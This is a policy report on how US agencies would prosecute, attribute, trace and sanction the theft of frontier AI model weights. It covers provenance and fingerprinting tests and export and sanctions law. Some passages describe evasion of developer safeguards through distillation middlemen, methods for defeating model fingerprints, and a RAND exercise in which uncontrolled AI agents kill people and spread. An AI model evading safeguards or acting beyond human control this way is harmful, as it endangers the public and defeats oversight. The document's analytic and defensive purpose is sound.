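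A thief who took frontier weights could expect a longer sentence, because the federal sentencing guidelines let a court consider what a stolen trade secret cost to develop. The defence would argue that the developer still had its model and could keep selling it. That argument would be weaker if the thief had passed the weights to a competitor.

The Ding case suggests that prosecutors should charge theft first and add espionage only when they can show a link to a government at the moment of copying. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, such proof usually comes from messages, payments or a documented relationship. The link would be easier to prove against a hacker on an intelligence service's payroll than against Ding, if the FBI could arrest the hacker.

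### Where the thief is

The FBI's best case is a thief who is an insider in the United States. Agents can search the insider's home, seize the drives and make an arrest, and an insider who faces ten years in prison has a reason to reveal where any other copies went. However, an arrest does not recover a copy that a buyer already has. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, sold stolen hacking tools to a Russian broker, pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was jailed for about seven years. The US government had no such leverage over the broker's Russian owner and resorted to sanctions, which King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes.

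If the thief were a criminal in a cooperating country, the local police would have to carry out any searches. About 80 countries belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has a round-the-clock network for urgent requests, so police there could preserve evidence within a day or so. Extradition takes longer. Canadian police arrested Connor Moucka in October 2024 over thefts earlier that year from customers of the data company Snowflake, and he agreed to extradition the following March. A suspect who fights extradition can delay it for years or defeat it. In 2018 a British court refused to send Lauri Love to the United States to face hacking charges, largely because of the risk to his health.

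Prosecutors usually can't bring officers of a foreign state to trial. China and Russia don't extradite their own citizens, and the United States can expel an officer with full diplomatic immunity but can't try them. In 2014 prosecutors charged five members of the Chinese military with hacking American companies, but none has stood trial in the United States.

A foreign intelligence officer can sometimes be arrested when he travels. In 2018 the FBI worked with a GE Aviation employee to draw Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer seeking engine secrets, to Belgium. Belgian police arrested him, and he was extradited within about six months. An American court sentenced him to 20 years, but he went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024. The operation used both of the FBI's roles, but it depended on finding the plot while Xu was still seeking the secrets. An officer who already had the weights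 would have little reason to travel to such a meeting.

### Whether indictments of foreign officers help

Prosecutors can charge people they don't expect to catch, and supporters of this practice say it deters hacking. Their best evidence comes from China. Prosecutors charged the five military officers in May 2014, and in September 2015 China agreed with the United States not to steal business secrets for commercial gain. In 2016, the security company FireEye found that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply since mid-2014. But FireEye also pointed to a reorganisation of the Chinese military and to wider publicity about its hacking, and the agreement followed American threats of sanctions, so it is hard to say how much the charges contributed.

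The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 a senior NSA official said that China was breaking the agreement. In December the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams argued that the indictments had failed to slow Chinese theft, and that bringing more without stronger action could make the United States look weak. Later events mostly support their argument. In September 2020 prosecutors charged five Chinese hackers whom security companies link to a group called APT41. By February 2022, according to Mandiant, the group had broken into the networks of at least six American state governments.

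Deterrence may work better on people who are not career officers. A contractor or engineer who hopes to travel, study or work in the West has more to lose from an arrest warrant. Ding's sentence of less than a year won't deter many of them, but losing a career at Google might.

Indictments have a stronger record as a source of information. They can name the unit responsible, describe its methods and list the accounts and servers it used, which helps other companies look for the same intruder. They also give allies a public account to support. After a theft of weights, AI companies and cloud providers might learn from an indictment which front companies to watch for. But an indictment could take months to prepare, and a confidential FBI warning would reach those companies sooner.

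Publishing the charges also reveals to the thief what the FBI knows. Prosecutors can avoid this by asking a judge to seal the indictment, which keeps it secret while they wait for the officer to travel to a country that would make an arrest. But a sealed indictment can't be used to warn the public, so prosecutors would have to decide whether an arrest was likely enough to justify keeping the charges secret.

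## How would the government establish who took the weights?

Investigators would start with the traces left on the developer's network, look for links to earlier intrusions, and ask what American and allied intelligence services know about the suspects. Their aim would be attribution, which means establishing who carried out the intrusion and on whose behalf, and stating how confident they are. Officials may privately reach a view within days, but when the hackers worked for a state, the government has usually taken months to say so in public.

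### From network traces to a suspect

Responders can often recover some of the intruder's tools and work out which IP addresses the intruder connected from and what hours they worked. The files taken can also suggest a motive. A thief who took the serving software along with the weights probably planned to run the model, while one who took billing records may have been after money. No single clue proves much, because different hackers can buy the same tools, work odd hours on purpose and route their connections through other people's machines.

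Analysts then compare these traces with earlier intrusions. Setting up servers, accounts and software takes effort, so hackers tend to reuse them. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory by the FBI, the NSA and the military's Cyber National Mission Force, gives a recent example. QTFY moved its scanning system to a new internet domain in December 2025 but kept the old server names, such as "mq-task". One of its email accounts, which had the group's name in the address, received complaints from two American victims in 2019 and 2020.

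Shared equipment makes this kind of evidence weaker. QTFY ran a network of hijacked routers and other devices that hid its users' locations, and the advisory reported signs that Chinese government staff in four parts of the country used it too. An attack from that network could have come from the company or from an official. Hackers also take over other groups' equipment. In 2019 the NSA and its British counterpart reported that a Russian group, Turla, had done this with Iranian hackers' servers and used them for its own spying.

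Intelligence can show who took the weights when the technical evidence can't. According to the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, Dutch intelligence officers got into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014, as well as a security camera that showed who entered its office, and passed what they learned to the Americans. An intercepted message or a well-placed human source could be just as useful after a theft of weights, but the agencies would need to have that access already or get it quickly.

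If an insider took the weights, access logs may point to a particular engineer on the first day. The harder task for investigators is then to find out whether anyone recruited the engineer and where the file went.

### What each agency adds

The FBI collects evidence inside the United States. This evidence is often easier to publish than an intercept, because publishing it is less likely to expose a spy or a tapped network.

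The NSA intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks. Once the FBI supplies an address or a piece of code, the NSA can search for it in data it has already collected. It might also see the weights arrive on a server abroad. But the agency had met a goal of cutting 2,000 people by December 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). The Record also describes a leadership gap of almost a year, which ended when the Senate confirmed General Joshua Rudd as director in March 2026.

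Rudd is now reorganising the NSA around five mission centres. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the work would begin in October. A Chinese theft of model weights would concern the AI, China and cyber centres. That could bring the right specialists together sooner, or leave three directors to settle which centre is responsible for the case.

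The CIA recruits human sources, who may know who ordered a theft and why. It also does its own hacking. *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency has raised its Center for Cyber Intelligence to a full mission centre, which gives it a stronger claim on money and staff. Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, credited the centre with helping American forces find Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, but gave no details. The CIA knew whom it was looking for in that operation, but it might not after a theft.

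The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) is supposed to combine the other agencies' findings, for example by noticing that an NSA intercept and an FBI server record concern the same person. The Obama administration created a centre for this in 2015, after the hack of Sony Pictures, according to ODNI's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center*. In 2025, under Tulsi Gabbard, ODNI's *Fact Sheet* called the centre redundant because another part of the office already followed cyber threats, and estimated that shrinking it would save $10 million a year. The Cipher Brief warned that the plan risked a return to the dysfunction that preceded the September 11 attacks.

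More cuts followed in 2026. In June, the office was believed to have returned intelligence staff on loan from other agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*). In July, the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a 30% staff reduction (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). It isn't publicly clear how much of the cyber centre is left.

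### Confidence levels

The agencies usually try to agree on a joint judgement and say how confident they are in it. ODNI's 2018 guide to cyber attribution defines three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|
| High | Beyond a reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative |
| Moderate | Clear and convincing, with only a circumstantial case for any alternative |
| Low | More than half of it points one way, but there are significant gaps |

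Confidence is separate from likelihood. The intelligence agencies' writing standards define "likely" as a probability of roughly 55% to 80% and "almost certainly" as 95% or more. Analysts may also be more confident about some parts of a case than others. For example, they might be very sure which company broke into a developer's network but much less sure who paid it.

Agencies sometimes disagree. In a January 2017 assessment, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia's president had wanted to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, but the NSA had only moderate confidence. The argument continued after publication, and Gabbard's fact sheet later called the assessment "manufactured".

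The confidence officials need depends on what they want to do. A confidential warning to other AI developers makes sense even at low confidence, because a mistake would do little harm. Officials would want far more certainty before retaliating against a foreign government, and prosecutors seeking an indictment need evidence they can use in court.

### How long public attribution takes

| Incident | Came to light | US government named the culprit | Time taken |
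|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures hack | November 24, 2014 | December 19, 2014: North Korea | 25 days |
| Theft of Democratic Party emails | June 14, 2016 | October 7, 2016: Russia | Almost 4 months |
| WannaCry ransomware | May 12, 2017 | December 18, 2017: North Korea | 7 months |
| SolarWinds espionage | December 13, 2020 | April 15, 2021: Russia's foreign intelligence service | 4 months |
| Microsoft Exchange hacks | March 2, 2021 | July 19, 2021: hackers tied to China's Ministry of State Security | 4½ months |
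| Colonial Pipeline ransomware | May 7, 2021 | May 10, 2021: the criminal group DarkSide | 3 days |
| Bybit cryptocurrency theft | February 21, 2025 | February 26, 2025: North Korea | 5 days |

In the quickest cases, investigators had evidence that a theft of weights might not provide. DarkSide ran an extortion business under its own name, and the Bybit thieves had to move the money across public ledgers. A spy who copies a model can keep it on a private machine without announcing the theft.

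Officials often know more than they announce. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Russia for the SolarWinds intrusions within a week of their discovery, but the government didn't formally do so until four months later, on the day it announced sanctions. Governments also use the delay to protect their sources and win allies' support. Slow public attribution doesn't prevent earlier action in private, but it does delay measures that must be justified publicly.

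Some groups operate for years before anyone names them. The earliest QTFY activity in the August 2026 advisory dates from May 2018, more than eight years before publication. In May 2024, the group took data from over 300 organisations.

### Hackers who work for several clients

Even after investigators identify the hackers, it may be unclear whether a government was behind them. In February 2024 someone posted internal files from i-Soon, a private Chinese security company, on the software site GitHub. The files showed that i-Soon had hacked foreign governments and telecommunications companies, and that its clients included China's Ministry of State Security, police ministry and military. The BBC and the Japanese broadcaster NHK each judged the documents authentic. China's foreign ministry denied involvement, saying China opposes all forms of cyberattack.

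In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two police ministry officers. They alleged that i-Soon carried out some break-ins at the ministries' request, for $10,000 to $75,000 per hacked email inbox. It allegedly carried out others on its own initiative, then offered to sell the data to at least 43 offices of the two ministries.

A company working that way could steal a model in March and sell it to a ministry in June. Investigators would be right to call it a commercial theft in April, but after the sale a government would have the weights even though no official had ordered the break-in. The timing would also weaken a prosecution for economic espionage, as it did in Linwei Ding's case.

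QTFY looks similar. In their advisory, the FBI, NSA and CNMF trace it to a private firm, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, which has business ties to the Ministry of State Security. One of the ministry units the firm dealt with had also given i-Soon two contracts in 2019. QTFY's members, who include former soldiers, have bought and sold access to victims' networks through freelance brokers. The people who first break into an AI company might therefore sell that access to someone else and never touch the weights themselves.

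### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

The closest recent case to a public attribution of model theft concerns distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

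The advisory alleges that the companies used "transfer stations", a grey market of middlemen that pass questions on to American services and disguise who is asking. According to the advisory, they switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one, and checked whether the developer had started giving them worse answers. Moonshot allegedly used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

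Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 was released in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, or the end date may be wrong. This doesn't undermine the main accusation, but China could exploit such a mistake in a more serious case.

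The agencies' only statement about Beijing's role was that the activity was "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" in the intelligence agencies' usual sense, they put the probability between 55% and 80%, but their summary gives no confidence level. The government could also have known about the activity without directing it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as one that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage but do not direct.

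The accusation built up over several months. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported distillation. Google's example involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House memo on April 23 blamed mostly China-based actors. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, singled out Moonshot in July. The joint advisory came more than six months after the companies' first complaints.

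This case was easier than a theft of weights would be, because a thief running stolen weights sends the developer nothing. Here, every question passed through the servers of the developers or of cloud companies they work with, which left accounts, payments and prompts to study. Even so, eSecurity Planet points out that heavy business use can produce some of the same patterns.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the allegations had no factual or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American companies had distilled Chinese models extensively. It offered talks, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI firms. The ministry had argued similarly in an earlier statement about Kimi K3, denying that Chinese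 companies had distilled American models while saying the practice was common in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

The ministry is right that distillation is widespread, and the agencies themselves call it a legitimate technique in the advisory. They objected to the scale and the evasion of the developers' restrictions. If hackers had copied a weights file, China couldn't call that normal business practice. It would more likely deny that the theft had happened, and the United States would need evidence that the model in question was the stolen one.

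### Comparing the weights

If investigators obtain a suspect model's weights, they can compare them directly with the original's. Further training changes the weights, but usually only slightly, so a modified copy still resembles its source.

One common measure is cosine similarity, which compares two models' weights as lists of numbers, *a* and *b*. It is calculated as (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching weights, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the square roots of the sums of each list's squared weights. Identical lists score 1. Unrelated random lists of *n* numbers usually score within about 1/√*n* of zero, or 0.001 for a million weights, so a score of 0.95 would be almost impossible to explain by chance.

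A careful thief can defeat this simple version. The order of the neurons inside a layer is arbitrary, so the thief can shuffle them and rearrange the connections to match. The model's outputs stay the same, but the two lists no longer line up.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents two tests for whether two models were trained separately. The first makes many shuffled copies of one model and checks whether the original resembles the other model more closely than the copies do. If the original is a closer match than all of 999 copies, the chance of a false match is one in 1,000. Across 210 pairs of open-weight models, this test found every related pair. The second test matches neurons by how they react to the same text, so it works even if a model has been shuffled. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch,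 though it doesn't give an exact error rate.

Cruder comparisons can raise suspicions of copying without proving it. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen, citing a correlation of 0.927 between the two. Huawei denied the accusation. The group had reduced each model to a few dozen summary numbers, which might be similar by coincidence in models with similar designs.

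### Comparing the answers

More often, investigators would be able to send prompts to a suspect model but not examine its weights. They can choose prompts and check whether its answers resemble the stolen model's more than an unrelated model's would.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was derived from another. In trials on more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were in fact derived. That is accurate enough to provide a lead but not to support a public accusation, since as many as one in ten of the flagged models was wrongly flagged. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion weights.

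*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) searches for prompts that reveal a model's particular preferences between words. It measures the share of the model's true descendants that this method catches, and reports that the method wrongly flags almost no unrelated models. The tests used variants of five open models, the largest with about 8 billion weights.

A third method uses the developer's private record of the random order in which the model was trained on its data. Models remember text from late in their training better than text from early on. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues checked whether a suspect model's memory followed the original model's training order, which an unrelated model's memory should not do. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with up to 12 billion weights.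 In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a match arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less.

A single unusual ability can sometimes reveal that a model is a copy. In 2024 two Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V, and users noticed that it resembled a Chinese model, MiniCPM. Llama3-V could read ancient characters from bamboo strips that the Chinese team had scanned and labelled but never published, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The students apologised and withdrew their model.

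Investigators would have to rule out two innocent or less serious explanations for matching answers. One is distillation, so the six companies in the September advisory would be especially hard to assess. The other is that the suspect service is secretly forwarding questions to the developer. The developer can check for this by sending the service an unusual question and searching its own logs for it.

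### Planting a fingerprint in advance

A developer can also train a secret response into its model before any theft. The model might, for example, always answer a particular meaningless phrase with the same unlikely word. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, calls such fingerprints "invasive" and those left by ordinary training "intrinsic". Nasery and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model with 8 billion weights could hold 24,576 invasive fingerprints without getting noticeably worse. A developer could therefore mark each stored copy differently and later work out which one had leaked. A Mistral customer's employee leaked one of the company's models in 2024, and the head of Mistral said it carried a watermark.

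Further training can erase these marks. *EverTracer* (2025) fine-tuned fingerprinted models on 6,000 to 52,000 examples. The success rate of one older method, HashChain, dropped to near 0%, and another gave inconsistent results. EverTracer's own method, which relies on the model having memorised certain text, kept a high success rate, but this was ordinary fine-tuning that wasn't meant to remove the marks. In 2025, a different team set out to defeat ten recent fingerprinting methods and got past all of them while keeping the models useful.

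### When the thief keeps the model private

None of these tests works on a model that investigators can't copy or query. An intelligence service could run stolen weights on a closed network for years without giving investigators a chance to do either. The NSA or CIA would have to get into that network or recruit someone with access to it.

Text the model produced might still get out, for example in a phishing email. Kuditipudi and colleagues could link a few hundred tokens of text to a model, but they had to repeat the last part of its training several times, which would be expensive for a frontier model. A match would prove little if the model was already on sale, because any customer could have used it to write the email. It would be much stronger evidence if only the developer had used the model before the theft.

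Even a conclusive match shows only whose model it is. The person running it may have bought it from the thief or downloaded it after a leak.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND ran an exercise four times from spring 2025, and one of the clearer results was how much attribution matters to a president's advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the exercise, a two-hour game in which the players acted as the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run.

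The game began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out and were spreading around the world.

In the first half, the players' choices depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly confront China and cooperate with it at the same time, so a wrong guess would have been damaging.

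Players also suggested steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They wanted the government to be able to analyse an AI system quickly, trace its origin and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Many noted that most people with the skills to do this are employed by private companies.

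The exercise is only indirect evidence about stolen weights. Its attack was violent and public, while a theft might go unnoticed. The designers also withheld the culprit's identity, so the players naturally wanted to know it. The week between the two halves was optimistic compared with most state attacks since 2014. But the Hugging Face break-in a year later showed that the idea of an AI culprit was realistic.

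While the FBI and the intelligence agencies work out who stole the weights, the government could start with steps that don't depend on the answer, such as warning other developers.

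## What could the Commerce and Treasury departments do?

Commerce can impose a new export restriction on a company within a day, and Treasury can freeze a foreign thief's American assets once it has enough evidence to name the thief. These steps mainly affect the people and companies a thief may need later, such as a chip dealer, a cloud company or a buyer for the model, and they don't recover the stolen file. Commerce weakened its position on November 19, 2026, when it removed the only export control written for model weights.

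### How export controls work

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out the goods, software and technology that need a licence to leave the country. Sending a file abroad counts as an export, and so can showing controlled technology to a foreign national in an American office (a "deemed export"). The rules still apply to American items once they are overseas, so moving one from Singapore to China may need another licence. A wilful violation can be punished by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

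Export licensing only works on people who want to stay within the law, such as a chip maker that checks the rules before shipping an order. It wouldn't stop someone who has broken into a developer's network from sending the weights abroad. Prosecutors could add an export charge to the indictment, but the thief would already face charges for the theft itself. Export law matters more to companies that deal with the thief afterwards and have American business to lose.

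### The rise and repeal of the control on weights

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in its last week in office. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. The weights had their own entry on Commerce's control list, 4E091, which covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the entry excluded open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one.

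In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, Commerce also warned cloud companies about training such a model for customers based in most foreign countries. If the weights were then exported without a licence, the cloud company could have "aided and abetted" the violation.

Companies were supposed to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told enforcement officials to ignore it (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, until November 2026, when the bureau repealed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mostly about chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal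 removed 4E091. It also removed the warning to cloud companies, according to Gayed's investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

As of December 2026, no licence requirement applies specifically to model weights. The Export Administration Regulations still cover most unpublished American software and technology. If weights fall into either category, the general rules that apply to them depend on who receives them.

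| Who receives the stolen weights | Would sending them break the EAR? |
|---|---|
| A private Chinese company that Commerce has not blacklisted | Probably not |
| A company on Commerce's Entity List | Yes, in most cases |
| The military intelligence services of China or Russia | Yes |
| China's Ministry of State Security | Unclear, because it is a civilian agency |
| Almost anyone in North Korea | Yes |

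Copying the weights would still be a crime in all five cases. But in the first case the thief might not have broken any export rule, and that would make it harder for Commerce to act against whoever handled the model next.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Commerce has used export law against a frontier model once, and it acted very fast. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Commerce can send one without writing a rule or going to court. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce normally uses these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and doesn't publish them.

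The letter to Anthropic was far broader. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says another American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, attributes the concerns to Amazon executives and NSA reviewers. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too.

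Commerce claimed two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

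Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access with no warning and no remedy under their contracts. More than 100 security researchers protested that the ban was holding up defensive work.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted a group of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. On June 30, 18 days after the episode began, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases future models. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls.

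### Was the order legal?

Mayer Brown's lawyers had several doubts. Under the EAR, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce hadn't identified that item. The bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet isn't an export if they receive no code or technology. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access, and this suggests that Commerce didn't have that power. Finally, the rule on military intelligence covers a short list of countries, but the letter covered all foreigners.

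Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The case's outcome is unclear. The withdrawal probably left the court with little to decide, so the legal questions may still be open.

They would be less of a problem after a theft. Sending a weights file to another country looks much more like an ordinary export than answering a foreigner's question does, and the advisory opinions on remote access wouldn't apply to it. The argument about the meaning of "technology" would remain. President Trump's executive order of June 2, ten days before the letter, disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that this did not extend to export controls, so Commerce kept this power.

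### What a letter could do after a theft

A letter like the one to Anthropic would achieve very little if the weights had already been stolen, because it would have no effect on the thief's copy. If Commerce ordered the developer to switch off the original, defenders would lose the model while the thief kept using it.

Letters to other companies would be more useful. In August 2022 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China and Russia, with immediate effect. After a theft, Commerce could tell chip suppliers within a day that sales to a suspected front company needed a licence. Officials could justify this on suspicion, well before they were ready to accuse anyone publicly.

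Each letter binds only the company that receives it. To bind everyone, Commerce would have to publish a rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category for sensitive items that don't yet have their own entry. Commerce used it in January 2020 for software that analyses satellite images, and the control took effect on the day it was published. A similar rule could cover the stolen model. The thief would ignore it, but anyone who later passed the weights to another country without a licence would break the EAR, whoever the recipient was.

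### Hosting, buying or servicing a stolen model

General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bans anyone from buying, storing, using, financing or servicing an item they know was exported in violation of the rules. Knowing includes being aware that a violation is very likely, so a company can't protect itself by declining to ask.

Commerce showed how far it might take this in May 2025, when it warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating American export controls. Users could face prison, fines or the loss of their export privileges, it said. Huawei is Chinese, and many of the users would have been too, but Commerce's theory was that the chips probably depended on American technology that someone had used without a licence. On the same theory, a cloud company in Dubai that knowingly hosted a stolen American model could be liable, as could a consultant who helped to fine-tune it.

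But General Prohibition 10 depends on an export violation. Under the 2025 rule, moving a frontier model's weights to China without a licence would have been one. Now that the rule has been repealed, a private Chinese company might be able to take the weights without committing an export violation. A new rule issued after the theft would help only with later transfers.

Commerce could also issue a temporary denial order against the thief, without a prior hearing, for a renewable period of up to 180 days. These orders normally bar others from supplying American items to the named person or acquiring such items from them, which would cover buying the stolen weights. Commerce would have to show that a violation was imminent, which again would be easier if exporting the weights clearly required a licence.

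Two other routes don't depend on the EAR. Buying or possessing a stolen trade secret can be a federal crime in itself. If a Chinese or Russian company sold a service built on the stolen model, Commerce could also ban that service from the American market, as it did with Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. The Kaspersky ban followed a long investigation, so a similar ban wouldn't help in the first weeks.

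All of these measures are hard to apply in practice because a cloud company usually can't see what its customers are running. If it rents servers to a shell company, it might have no reason to suspect anything. The government could change that by sending hosts a description of the stolen files and the accounts linked to the thief. A host that did nothing after such a warning would find it much harder to claim it didn't know.

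### If the thief publishes the weights

The EAR don't apply to published software and technology, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The definition doesn't require that the owner be the one who publishes it. On a plain reading, weights that a thief posted for anyone to download would therefore fall outside the EAR, and General Prohibition 10 would not apply to people who downloaded them.

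Commerce could argue instead that the export control still applies, because the developer never agreed to release the weights and the legal restrictions on passing them on remain even if nobody observes them. A court might be reluctant to let a thief cancel an export control by releasing the stolen weights. No court appears to have decided this for AI weights, and the answer could depend on how widely the file had spread.

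In 2020, Commerce changed a definition in the EAR so that files for making guns on 3D printers and similar machines stay controlled even when someone posts them online. It could write the same kind of exception for a named model. That would give it clear authority over American websites and cloud companies, but it would have no hope of enforcing the rule against thousands of individuals with a copy.

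The 2025 rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. If someone had posted a stolen frontier model online, it might have counted as the new best open-weight model, and the rule would then have stopped covering every closed model weaker than it.

### The Entity List

The Entity List is Commerce's main blacklist of foreign companies and organisations. Anyone sending a listed company items covered by the EAR needs a licence, which Commerce usually refuses. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides whom to add.

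Listing the thief would cut off its lawful supply of American chips and software. That would hurt an AI company that buys them openly, but it would hardly affect an intelligence service, which is unlikely to order them in its own name. The list restricts what a company can receive, not what it can sell, so listing the thief wouldn't by itself make it illegal to buy the stolen model.

Recent practice suggests that a listing might never come. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported in June 2026 that the committee had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the list the year before, but the administration had not published the decisions, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that the list had gained no new entries since October 2025. DeepSeek remained off the list even though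 Anthropic had accused it and other companies of distilling Claude.

The US government still had a reason to hold back in late 2026. On November 9, as part of the two countries' trade truce, China extended its own suspension of sanctions on certain American companies by only two months (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026)). If the US government discovered a Chinese theft in December, adding the thief to the Entity List could put the next extension at risk.

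### Chips and cloud computing

The November 2026 rule gives Commerce a better way to restrict a thief's computing power. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, because Commerce didn't treat remote access as an export. The rule requires a licence to supply those chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence then, and one that was already serving them has until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

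"Large amounts" means more than 12 million units of Commerce's measure of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This is a sensible limit for stopping a company from training a frontier model, but a thief doesn't need to train one. About 16 H100s have enough memory to run a one-terabyte model for a small number of users. Renting that many would keep the thief far below the limit, unless the same data centre also had bigger Chinese customers.

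The rule depends on data centres checking who owns their customers, so a thief could try to hide behind a company in a country the rule doesn't cover. Commerce has also loosened its policy on direct sales. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption against licences for selling some chips to China with case-by-case review.

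### Treasury's sanctions

Treasury's strongest measure is to "block" a person or company. Americans must then freeze any of the target's property that they hold and stop nearly all business with it. The ban covers buying as well as selling, so unlike an Entity List entry, it would bar Americans from buying the stolen model from the thief. Foreign banks often cut off blocked companies too, because they fear losing access to dollars.

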